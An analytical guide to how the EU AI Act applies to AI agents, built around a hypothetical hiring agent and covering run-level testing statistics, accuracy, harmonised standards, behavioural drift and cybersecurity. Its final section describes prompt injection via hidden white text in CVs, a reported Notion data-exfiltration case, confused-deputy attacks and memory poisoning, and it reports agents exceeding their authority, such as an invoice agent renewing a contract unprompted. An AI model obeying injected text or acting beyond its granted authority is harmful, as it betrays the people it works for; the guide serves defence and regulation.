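Testing each step separately makes an agent seem more reliable than it is over a whole run. If every step is 99% reliable and a run has twenty steps, the chance that all twenty go right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For a run to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that any failure spoils the run. Neither assumption holds for real agents. An agent may repeat a failed database query, which makes the run more reliable than calculated. An agent that misreads the job description at the start may carry the mistake through every later step, and each of those steps might look fine when tested alone. It is therefore sensible to test complete runs.

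Suppose the software company runs the agent 3,000 times on realistic applications, one applicant per run. It counts a failure whenever the agent drops a qualified applicant without telling the recruiter, and it finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in succession is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 0.1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

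At a failure rate of up to 0.1%, the agent could wrongly drop up to 50 people a year for a customer with 50,000 annual applicants. If the company had seen a single failure in the 3,000 runs, this bound would have been about 79 people. To lower it to five, the company would need 30,000 runs without a failure.

The Act sets no number, so the provider has to judge whether 50 is acceptable and defend the threshold it chooses. It could point out that human recruiters also overlook good applicants, probably much more often. That seems a fair comparison, but the provider would need figures for the recruiters too, and one recruiter's mistakes are less likely to be repeated across employers than those of a product they all use.

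The calculation also holds only under some fairly demanding conditions.

The runs have to be independent. A company that writes 30 test CVs and runs each one 100 times has 3,000 runs. But if failures depend mainly on the CV, it has closer to 30 independent observations, and 30 observations without a failure only put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

The test tasks have to resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of the 3,000 test applicants, or 60, have foreign qualifications. Even if the agent handles all 60 correctly, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as about 5%. If the share is the same among the customer's 50,000 applicants, 1,000 people have foreign qualifications, and all 50 of the possible failures could fall on them. An overall failure rate can therefore hide the kind of unfairness that made recruitment a high-risk use. The remedy is to give small groups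 a larger share of the test than they have of the population.

The hiring agent is also hard to test realistically because it ranks applicants against each other, and testing one applicant per run leaves out that comparison. If a normal run handles 180 applicants, a customer with 50,000 applicants a year needs only about 280 runs, so 3,000 complete test runs would equal more than ten years of its recruitment. The computing may be affordable, but someone also has to decide whether the agent wronged anybody in each of the 3,000 batches.

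Providers can get closer to real conditions by testing with a customer before release. Article 60 allows this for Annex III systems, with safeguards such as informed consent and the ability to disregard the system's decisions. A trial at the supermarket chain would supply real CVs, including broken files, although applicants who agree to take part may not be typical.

Test runs are evidence of how an agent will behave after release only if they use the tools it will use then. Three thousand runs with a known candidate database and a known calendar provide no evidence about how the agent will use a translation service that it first discovers six months after release. A provider can describe the population its test runs are sampled from if it restricts the agent to a fixed list of tools, but not if it lets the agent look for tools at runtime.

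Attackers are a separate problem because they do not choose inputs at random. If one applicant finds a hidden sentence that moves a CV to the top of the list, others will copy it, and a failure that never occurred in 3,000 ordinary runs may occur every day. Random sampling cannot bound how often this happens, so the provider needs people who deliberately try to break the agent, and limits on the agent that hold even when an attack succeeds.

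*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a better case against pre-release assessment than the argument based on the number of paths an agent can take. It calls the Act's premises of bounded systems and stable risks "brittle" for agents that act and adapt on their own. Behaviour tested before release may not represent behaviour afterwards, and more test runs cannot resolve that problem.

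How much it matters depends on the agent's design. The premises hold reasonably well for a hiring agent with a narrow job, a fixed model version, fixed tools and limited memory. They hold badly for a general office agent that writes its own notes and finds its own tools. Nannini and colleagues draw the line in a similar place. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace, which leaves room for agents whose changes the provider can follow. (When such a change requires a new assessment is a question of its own.)

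### Accuracy and robustness

A provider also needs to know what to measure. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that accuracy requires a standard for judging an output correct or incorrect. Their example is an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention, a task with no single correct output.

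Only some of the hiring agent's work can be checked against a right answer. The software company can check 1,000 CVs by hand for a forklift licence and report that the agent extracted this information correctly from, say, 985 of them. But there is no right answer to which five of 160 people deserve an interview, and two experienced recruiters might agree on three names and disagree about the rest. If the company declares that its ranking is "94% accurate", the figure probably means agreement with past decisions, which may have been unfair.

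Accuracy is still a partly useful measure for open-ended tasks. There are many good shortlists of five, but a list containing someone without the legally required licence is wrong. The company can measure such clear errors, and it can ask several recruiters to rate shortlists without knowing whether a person or the agent compiled them. These ratings assess quality and show how much the recruiters disagree, so they are less misleading than a single accuracy figure.

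Robustness fits agents better because the company can test it without knowing the correct answer. It can run the same 160 applications again in a different order, or convert the CVs to another file format, and see whether the shortlist changes. If the order of the files affects who gets an interview, something is wrong, whatever the best shortlist would have been. The company can also make the calendar tool return an error and see whether the agent stops, retries or invents a date.

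Robustness can't replace a judgement of quality, though. An agent that always ranks applicants alphabetically is extremely robust.

Gardhouse and Oueslati also argue that the Act treats robustness too narrowly, focusing on technical redundancy and neglecting subtler failures such as objectives that gradually shift or breakdowns that appear only after long use. This is true of the Act's examples, which are backup and fail-safe plans, but the duty in Article 15(4) is wider. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, in particular those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. That seems to cover an agent losing track of its task after forty emails with an applicant. The main gap is that the Act specifies no method of testing for such failures, which short test runs would miss.

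### The vending-machine trials

Gardhouse and colleagues recount two trials by the AI company Anthropic that illustrate what longer runs can reveal. In the first, which Anthropic described in June 2025, its model Claude ran a small vending machine in an office. Claude had to choose stock that employees would want, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit.

Claude did parts of the job well. It noticed demand for speciality drinks, found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. But it had lost money by the end of the month. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked and did not recognise that people were exploiting its prices. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

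Anthropic repeated the trial some months later with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. Results in the company's own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system later gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine. The loss there was more than $1,000 according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but "hundreds of dollars" according to the newspaper's headline.

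The specific mistakes are of limited interest now because the models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them. These were also individual trials without controls, so they can't establish a failure rate. The contrast between the two offices is more useful because it shows that a provider testing the second version only on its own premises would have seen encouraging results that poorly predicted what would happen among a different group of people.

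Gardhouse and colleagues take the trials as a sign that agents can be competent at some tasks and fail unpredictably at others. That is fair, but the trials can also support the case for testing before release. The newsroom trial exposed the weaknesses quickly and at little expense, with nothing more valuable than a games console at stake. An equivalent trial of the hiring agent would have people who did not build it submit CVs, ask for favours and try to persuade it to shortlist them. It would have to last for weeks, because an agent that performs well at first may get worse later.

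### What developers disclose

Buyers and researchers cannot easily tell whether developers run tests like these. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by Leon Staufer and colleagues cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, documents the technical and safety features of agents already in use. It finds that most developers disclose little about safety or evaluations, including tests by outsiders. Some companies may test thoroughly without publishing the results.

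Conformity assessment will only partly change this. Under internal control, the provider keeps the technical documentation and shows it to the authorities on request. The supermarket chain gets the instructions for use, which include the declared accuracy figures. A rejected applicant sees neither, nor does a researcher who wants to know whether the 3,000 test runs used 3,000 different CVs.

### The standards in late 2026

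Harmonised standards could settle many of these questions, for example by fixing how many runs a provider needs, how different they must be and how to test an agent on long tasks. CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Drafts have the prefix "prEN", and finished European standards have "EN". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the Act before its reference can appear in the Official Journal.

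| Standard | Subject | Article | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Adopted July 2026, Official Journal reference announced October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft sent for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft sent for enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
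| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 |

EN 18286 is the only standard to have completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The two drafts from May, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to the national members for enquiry, the stage at which members and other interested parties can comment.

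EN 18286 helps the software company with the first step of Annex VI, the check on its quality management system. It creates no presumption that the hiring agent is accurate, robust or secure. The company can now follow an official standard for organising its tests, but none of the standards in the table specifies what result would be good enough for a candidate-ranking agent.

Standards for accuracy and robustness are especially uncertain. In the January 2026 drafts that Nannini and colleagues describe, prEN 18229-2 covered both. By July, Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229-2 as the transparency part. Its list of the committee's major projects included no general standard for accuracy and robustness, only narrower ones such as evaluation methods for computer vision. The work may well continue under another number. A separate framework for AI conformity assessment, prEN 18285, was also still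 in development.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the drafts deal with agents. Most drafts were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so the researchers often inferred from the Act itself what a standard would have to contain. They report that the risk-management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness, and that CEN and CENELEC have publicly recognised agents as a distinct challenge. They are more definite about security, reporting that the working documents for prEN 18282 did not reflect a major survey of attacks on agents or a list of the ten main agent risks by OWASP, a software-security organisation. Both came too late for the drafting cycle.

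Gardhouse and Oueslati want the committee to address agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, the handling of personal data across changing contexts, and the meaning of accuracy, consistency and robustness for open-ended tasks. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully cover the risks from agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, so the two warnings are not independent, but they are consistent with what people outside the committee can see of the drafts.

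On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards bodies develop EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The timetable makes late additions difficult. To speed things up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on delayed drafts that pass the enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, which the committee is to start immediately after publication. So if a national standards body uses the enquiry to propose a test method for long agent runs, the first edition can appear without it. Providers may be following that edition when the hiring rules begin in December 2027.

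## Substantial modification: when new memory or new tools require a new assessment

A conformity assessment describes an agent as it was on one date. Suppose the hiring agent passes its assessment in January 2028. By July it has stored 400 notes about the supermarket chain's recruiters, gained a translation tool and moved to a newer language model. The software company has to know which of these changes require a new assessment. The January file would soon be out of date if none of them did, but the company would never finish assessing the agent if all of them did.

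### The test in Article 3(23)

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition in Article 3(23), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* reproduces, has four elements:

1. There is a change to the AI system.
2. It comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
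4. The change affects compliance with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

A change is substantial only if all four elements are present. A large change that the provider planned is not substantial, and neither is an unplanned change that does not affect the system's compliance or purpose.

Read literally, the word "affects" covers changes of any size, for better or worse, so it includes an unplanned update that makes the ranking fairer. CERRE also reads the definition as covering changes in either direction, so a modification could even take a system out of the high-risk class. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is broader still and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A sensible reading needs some threshold, and CERRE suggests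 asking whether a change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness, or adds functions that bring new risks.

A change of purpose can be just as hard to judge. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs and then uses it for every job it advertises. The software is the same and the use is still recruitment, but the system now ranks applicants for jobs it was not assessed for, such as accounting. CERRE considers a move from one use listed in Annex III to another to be a substantial modification, but finds the law unclear on expansion within a single listed use.

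After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new, and a customer that made the change may become its provider. The provider of the hiring agent would repeat its internal assessment, though probably not all of it. As CERRE notes, EU product guidance does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect.

### The exemption for changes determined in advance

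Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

An agent with persistent memory may "learn" in this sense even though its weights stay the same. Recital 128 puts the word in quotation marks and explains it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to describe an agent that ranks applicants differently after reading its own notes. The classification may not matter much, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes the provider foresaw, whether or not the system learns. The difference between "foreseen" and "pre-determined" matters more, because a provider can foresee that memory will influence rankings without having determined how much.

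### The Blue Guide and the idea of a change as an event

The concept comes from older product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on EU product rules last revised in 2022, contains a test for software, which Nannini and colleagues set out. A software change creates a new product if three conditions hold together:

- The update modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
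- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Updates that do not affect compliance count as maintenance. The test is narrower than Article 3(23), which requires no increase in risk.

The Blue Guide, Article 3(23) and Article 43(4) all treat a change as an event. The Blue Guide refers to an update that somebody releases. Article 3(23) compares the system before and after "a change". Article 43(4) comes closest to allowing gradual adaptation, but only if the provider settles the permitted changes at one time, before release. Treating a change as an event works for a security patch, because an engineer can identify the day it was applied and retest the product.

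The hiring agent changes gradually as it accumulates 400 notes, so no single day marks the modification. The first note might record that a recruiter likes retail experience, and the fortieth that she rejected someone with a two-year gap in employment. By the four-hundredth, the agent may be ranking parents who return to work lower than it did in January, although no single note had a noticeable effect. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch between discrete events and continuous adaptation the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

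Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the current deployer keeps using the system. This matters for an agent that drifts in place because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, nobody makes it "available" again, so the Blue Guide's last condition may never hold. Article 3(23) also measures change against the initial assessment, which supports comparing July's agent with January's and counting the notes together. It is still difficult to tell when the accumulated change became large enough.

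### Six ways the hiring agent can change

| Change | Example | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a documented tool list | Checks calendars before ranking instead of after | No, if the provider assessed this behaviour |
| Learning within a session | Gives more weight to night shifts after a recruiter's remark | No, if the provider assessed this behaviour |
| Accumulating memory | Stores 400 notes on recruiters' preferences | Depends on the limits the provider set and tested |
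| Gaining a tool | Can now translate references or analyse videos | Likely if the tool influences rankings and was not planned |
| Receiving a new base model | Runs on the next version of the rented model | Likely unless the provider planned and tested for it |
| Retraining | Learns from the last twelve months of applications | Not if determined in advance, otherwise likely |

Nannini and colleagues treat choosing from a documented tool list, learning within a session and retrieving documents as normal operation for a well-documented agent. This applies only if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour and assessed its risks. Listing the tools is not enough. For example, an agent with a web browser and an email account could start looking up applicants' social media profiles and emailing them questions about what it finds. Both tools are on the list, but the provider may never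 have considered their combined use.

Memory is the most difficult case because the same mechanism can be harmless or serious. A note that one recruiter is away on Fridays only affects the calendar. A note that she prefers "energetic" people can affect which applicants over 50 get an interview. The provider could store the two kinds separately and keep the second kind away from the ranking step. The agent would be less helpful to that recruiter, but the provider could then predict much better what memory can do. (An attacker can also plant notes deliberately, which is a security problem as well.)

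Whether a new tool requires a new assessment depends mainly on what it contributes to the decision. A time-zone converter is unlikely to affect compliance. CERRE's retailer adds a function that analyses applicants' videos and recommends who fits the job, and starts using attendance data to evaluate existing staff for promotion. CERRE considers the combination likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it. The translation service falls between these cases because it only converts text, but a bad translation can keep an applicant from getting an interview.

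A tool can also change while the agent stays the same. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another monitors patients afterwards, setting its alarm thresholds partly by that estimate. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which improves its estimates for elderly patients. The monitoring system may then perform worse, because it receives scores unlike those used to validate it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The same problem could affect the hiring agent if the company behind its candidate database changes how it scores experience. Because the agent itself would not change, its provider needs notice of such changes from the supplier or regular tests that would reveal them.

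A new base model is easier to notice but harder to foresee, because the provider can write in January that it will adopt newer models but cannot describe the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. Even a generally stronger model may rank the same 160 applicants differently. The exemption in Article 43(4) does not help much, because replacing a model is not a case of the system continuing to learn. The provider would have to argue that it planned the replacement within the meaning of Article 3(23). That argument is reasonable if the January file specifies the tests that any new model must pass, but weak if it only mentions that upgrades will happen.

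Retraining alters the weights, but it is one of the easier changes to handle under the law because it produces a numbered version that the provider can test before it is used on any applicant. CERRE describes an HR department that periodically retrains its system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift performance across demographic groups. A provider can determine the schedule, the kind of data and the acceptable shift in advance. Nannini and colleagues regard learning after release as a possible substantial modification when the provider did not foresee and test it.

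### Whether a drifting agent can meet the requirements at all

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in a deployed agent's behaviour caused by memory, new tools or new data rather than by a discrete update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply, because a provider must be able to show that the agent stays within the behaviour covered by its assessment. A provider that cannot detect a departure from that behaviour cannot show this, and so fails the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release.

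Article 15 and the monitoring duty in Article 72 provide a solid basis for the duty to keep checking. But an agent can leave the assessed range and still meet the requirements. For example, an agent that has become better at recognising foreign qualifications has left the range harmlessly. It may need a new assessment, which it could well pass.

A change in rankings can also be "untraceable" in two ways. The provider may be unable to detect it, or may detect it but be unable to explain it. Failing to detect it is much worse, because a provider that sees fewer applicants over 50 getting through can clear the agent's memory and investigate later, even if it never finds the notes that caused the change. The provider could also prevent this kind of drift, for example by giving the ranking step no access to memory.

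Whether a new assessment is needed then depends largely on whether drift within documented limits is "foreseen". Suppose the January file states that memory may shift any group's selection rate by up to two percentage points, and by July one group's rate has shifted by one point. The provider foresaw a shift of that kind and size, even though nobody knew which notes the agent would write. CERRE similarly argues that changes in systems that learn in use may escape the rule if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

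That seems the better reading, as long as the limits are measurable and the provider has tested the agent near them, for example with a memory full of one-sided notes. A sentence such as "rankings may evolve with use" would cover every outcome and make the test meaningless. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. Under internal control, nobody outside the company has to approve that choice before release.

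A change can also be unlawful even if the provider foresaw it. If the two-point shift amounts to unfair treatment of older applicants, the agent violates the requirements whether or not the provider predicted the shift in the file. Article 3(23) only determines when the provider has to repeat the assessment.

The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues therefore holds only for agents whose providers have neither limited the drift nor found a way to measure it. They add that no one has yet published tools for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems. This is a serious obstacle for a general office agent with thousands of different tasks, but less so for a hiring agent, because its provider can at least count whom the agent selects.

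Nannini and colleagues are wrong to write that the essential requirements are "already binding" and to call this the current legal position. The high-risk duties had not begun when they wrote in April 2026, and the July amendment has since postponed them to December 2027 for hiring. These requirements do not yet stop a company from selling a hiring agent whose behaviour changes in ways that cannot be traced, though data protection and discrimination law already apply. Elsewhere in the guide, they recommend planning around December 2027.

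### Snapshots, baselines and thresholds

As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose treating an agent's changing state as a series of versions, even though nobody releases a new version. For the hiring agent, this could work as follows.

1. **Take snapshots.** At fixed intervals, say every Sunday night, the provider saves the list of tools, the contents of memory and the policies that govern what the agent may do. It should also record the exact model version, since a replay is of little use if the model has changed unnoticed.
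2. **Establish a baseline.** During the conformity assessment, the provider measures the behaviour that matters, such as selection rates by group, the share of CVs misread, how often each tool is called and how often recruiters overrule the agent.
3. **Set thresholds and monitor.** The provider decides in advance how far each measure may move. Software compares live figures with the baseline and raises an alarm when one crosses its threshold.
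4. **Decide and record the decision.** A named person follows a written procedure to determine whether the change meets the test in Article 3(23). The outcome may be to do nothing, restore an older memory, or suspend the agent and assess it again.

The snapshots are valuable mainly because they allow a controlled comparison. If selection rates change between January and July, the cause may be a change in the agent or in the applicants, and the provider cannot easily tell which without snapshots. With them, the provider can give the agent the same 1,000 applications twice, once with January's memory and once with July's. If the model and tools are identical, any difference beyond the normal variation between runs must come from memory.

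This procedure has drawbacks. The provider has to keep old model versions available, which may be outside its control if it rents the model. Snapshots also preserve personal data that an applicant may later ask the company to erase. Finally, the procedure does not set the thresholds, and choosing them requires judgement about fairness as much as about engineering.

### How many applicants it takes to notice

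Thresholds need enough data to support them. In an illustrative case, the agent passed 27.6% of applicants over 50 on to a recruiter at assessment and 23.4% in a later period, a fall of 4.2 percentage points.

The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of applicants from the group in each period. With 400 applicants in each period, it is about 3.1 points. The fall is only 1.4 times as large, and a 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 2, so the agent may have become much harsher towards older applicants or may not have changed at all.

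With 2,000 applicants in each period, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The same fall is three times that, and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.9 points. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 400 comparisons.

A chain with 50,000 applicants a year, a tenth of them over 50, would need about a month to receive applications from 400 people over 50 and almost five months to receive 2,000. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, 2,000 would take two years. Combining data from all the provider's customers would be faster, but it could hide changes in individual agents, because each customer's agent has its own memory. One chain's agent may become harsher and another's more lenient while the overall rate stays at 27.6%. Replaying a fixed set of test applications is also faster, since the provider can include as many applications from small groups as it likes.

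Frequent checking also creates false alarms. A provider that compares ten groups every month makes 120 comparisons a year, and at the 5% significance level about six would look significant even if nothing had changed. The provider could require stronger evidence for each alarm, but it would then take longer to notice real drift.

To detect bias related to ethnicity or disability, the provider also needs data that EU law specially protects. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

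Even a clear fall does not settle the legal question, because memory may not have caused it. Perhaps the chain began advertising more jobs that require a forklift licence, and fewer older applicants had one. If a replay shows that memory did cause the fall, the provider still has to decide whether a drop of 4.2 points affects compliance, because the Act provides no figure.

### What is known about how fast agents drift

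Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, tried to estimate how quickly multi-agent systems change with use. Rath simulated 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance, with a median length of 127 interactions, and took the first 20 interactions of each as a baseline. Rath then combined twelve measures of stability into an index, including how similar the answers stayed, which tools the agents chose, how well they coordinated and how often a person had to intervene.

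In the simulation, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the decline accelerated later. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath also estimates that tests of fewer than 50 turns would catch only a quarter of eventual drift cases. If the same held for the hiring agent, a short test before release would probably miss the drift. A busy recruiter might reach the 73rd interaction within a week.

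These figures are weak evidence, however. They come from modelled behaviour with synthetic labels for correct answers, not from agents in commercial use, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. Nannini and colleagues call the study empirical and cite it as showing that degradation is measurable, which overstates what a simulation can establish. Part of the result is also circular, because the index includes the rate of human intervention, so low-scoring systems would be expected to need more interventions. The simulated agents were modelled on GPT-4 and Claude 3-series systems, which are several generations behind those now on sale.

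Despite the usual worry about memory, it may also help keep an agent's behaviour stable. Simulated systems with an explicit long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability than those that relied on conversation history alone. Rath suggests that stored records can anchor behaviour. Reminding agents of examples from the baseline period also reduced drift by about 70%. Both results are plausible and worth testing on real agents. But the index measures stability rather than fairness, so a hiring agent with a firmly stored prejudice would score well on it.

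### Plans for change in American medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has an established method for approving changes to medical devices in advance. Under a 2022 statute, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules.

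This resembles Article 43(4), but the plan can also cover updates that the manufacturer makes by hand. A similar plan for the hiring agent might permit a new model version that passes the original tests, quarterly retraining on the same kind of data, and new calendar tools that do not affect ranking. It could exclude video analysis. Under Article 3(23), the provider could then argue that it had planned each permitted change, and an authority could check that argument against the plan.

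The FDA reviews such plans before they take effect, whereas the provider of a hiring agent would write and approve its own plan and judge its own compliance with it. An authority might see the file only after a complaint. Copying the FDA's format without the review would make the provider's work more orderly but add no independent check.

Change control plans also suit discrete changes better than memory, because a manufacturer can list its next three software updates but not the next 400 notes an agent will write. For memory, a plan would have to specify limits, measurements and the point at which the agent must stop. Another weakness is that a plan can leave out systems that depend on the one it covers. In CERRE's hospital example, the recalibration followed a declared change control plan, but the plan covered only the risk-scoring system and not the monitoring system that relied on its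 scores.

CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidance on substantial modification list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. It also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, whose criteria include whether a software update introduces new threats or makes known ones more likely. Such lists would help with tools and models but would be less useful for memory, where the same kind of change may be substantial in one case and not in another.

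### Agents already on the market

Article 111(2) applies a related test to high-risk systems already on the market. These systems lose their exemption if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from the date the rules begin (2 December 2027 for the hiring agent, 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products), according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The exemption covers "operators", so an employer using an exempt agent is also exempt from the Act's high-risk duties for deployers.

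The Act does not define a significant change in design. Recital 177 explains that the concept is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that definition is hard to apply here. Article 3(23) compares a change with what the provider foresaw in the initial conformity assessment, and an agent released in November 2027 may not have needed one. An authority could treat every later change as unforeseen, or it could accept the provider's old design documents as a substitute. The second option seems fairer to a provider that kept good records, but it also gives providers a reason to overstate which changes they had planned.

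The exemption gives companies an incentive to let agents change through memory rather than redesign. A company that replaces its agent's ranking component in 2028 has probably changed the design and must bring the agent into compliance. If another company leaves the code alone while its agent accumulates notes, it can argue that the design has not changed because it always included memory. That agent might change more in practice than the first and still be exempt. An authority could answer that the equivalence in Recital 177 makes the effect on compliance decisive, but the word "designs" in the article supports the company's argument.

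For many agents, the exemption may not last long. Developers of language models regularly retire old versions, and a company that rents its model must then move to another. The replacement probably counts as a significant change in design if it alters how the agent ranks people. In that case, a hiring agent sold in November 2027 would need its first conformity assessment when the developer retires the old model.

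## Cybersecurity: where the boundary lies when an agent reads untrusted material

An outsider can also deliberately change an agent's behaviour. Anyone can apply for the warehouse job, so anyone can give the hiring agent text to read. Suppose an applicant's CV includes an instruction to rank that applicant first, written in white type on a white background. The recruiter cannot see the instruction, but the agent reads it with the rest of the file. If the agent complies, the applicant has changed the outcome without stealing a password or breaking into a system.

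In September 2025, Abi Raghuram reported that hidden white text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a workplace notes app, send a company's client data to an outside server. The software developer Simon Willison recounts the report in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

### The perimeter model and its premises

Conventional security puts a perimeter around a system, a boundary at which defenders check whatever comes in. Firewalls, passwords and virus scanners all work this way. The model rests on three premises:

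1. Defenders can tell inside from outside.
2. Data is not instruction. Software may store, sort or display a stranger's file, but it does not take orders from it.
3. An authenticated insider acts for its principal, meaning the person or organisation it works for.

All three had exceptions long before there were agents (a bribed employee breaks the third), but they held often enough to build on.

The hidden line weakens the first premise as soon as the agent opens the file, because text from outside now sits in the agent's context beside the recruiter's request. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. If the extractor copies part of the CV into the candidate database, an agent that searches the database next month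 will also find the applicant's words, in what looks like an internal record.

The second premise holds for most older software. A database can store a CV containing the words "delete all records" without deleting anything. One exception is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison named prompt injection after it. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. It would also be less useful if it ignored every instruction in a document, because recruiters do write instructions such as "use the selection criteria in the attached job description".

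As for the third premise, the agent logs in to the candidate database with valid credentials. If the hidden line asks for the other applicants' phone numbers, the database receives an authenticated query from a known user, much like the agent's earlier queries, even though the agent is now following the applicant's instruction. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the company has authorised there.

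### Four different problems

People often use "prompt injection" for everything that can go wrong here. It helps to keep four problems apart, because they need different defences.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection indirect when an attacker plants the text in a web page or document, and direct when the attacker adds it to the user's own input. Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, in which someone talks a model into doing what its developer forbids, as a recruiter might do with the hiring agent. An applicant who injects text is working against the recruiter.

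A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority for someone else. The applicant has no right to query the candidate database, but the agent does, so the applicant gets the agent to query it. This can also happen between agents. A scheduler that may only see calendars could ask the ranker, which has wider access, for an applicant's medical notes. Filtering suspicious text won't reliably prevent this, because the request may look ordinary. The ranker's tools need to check on whose behalf the request was made.

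An agent can misuse its permitted access even when no attacker is involved. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The company's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Similarly, the hiring agent might use its email tool to ask an applicant's current employer for a reference. The reason is plausible, but the applicant may have to explain to their boss why they are looking for another job.

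Memory poisoning plants false information or an instruction in an agent's persistent memory, and its effect appears in a later session. A hidden line might get the hiring agent to store a note that certificates from one training company count double. That day's ranking looks normal, but three weeks later another applicant with one of those certificates rises to the top, with nothing suspicious in their CV. An investigator who examines only the later session will not find the cause.

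### Why an instruction to the model is not an access control

The provider can add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it to ignore any orders in CVs. This is easy to do and probably helps, but Nannini and colleagues argue that a written prohibition is not a security control, since the model may not follow it. The provider's sentence and the applicant's hidden line are both text in the same context, and they can make certain outputs more or less likely but cannot make any output impossible.

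An access control removes an agent's ability to take certain actions. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises email. It only needs to read the inbox, so its interface should offer only a reading function. The agent then can't send or delete anything through that interface, however cleverly an attacker phrases an injection.

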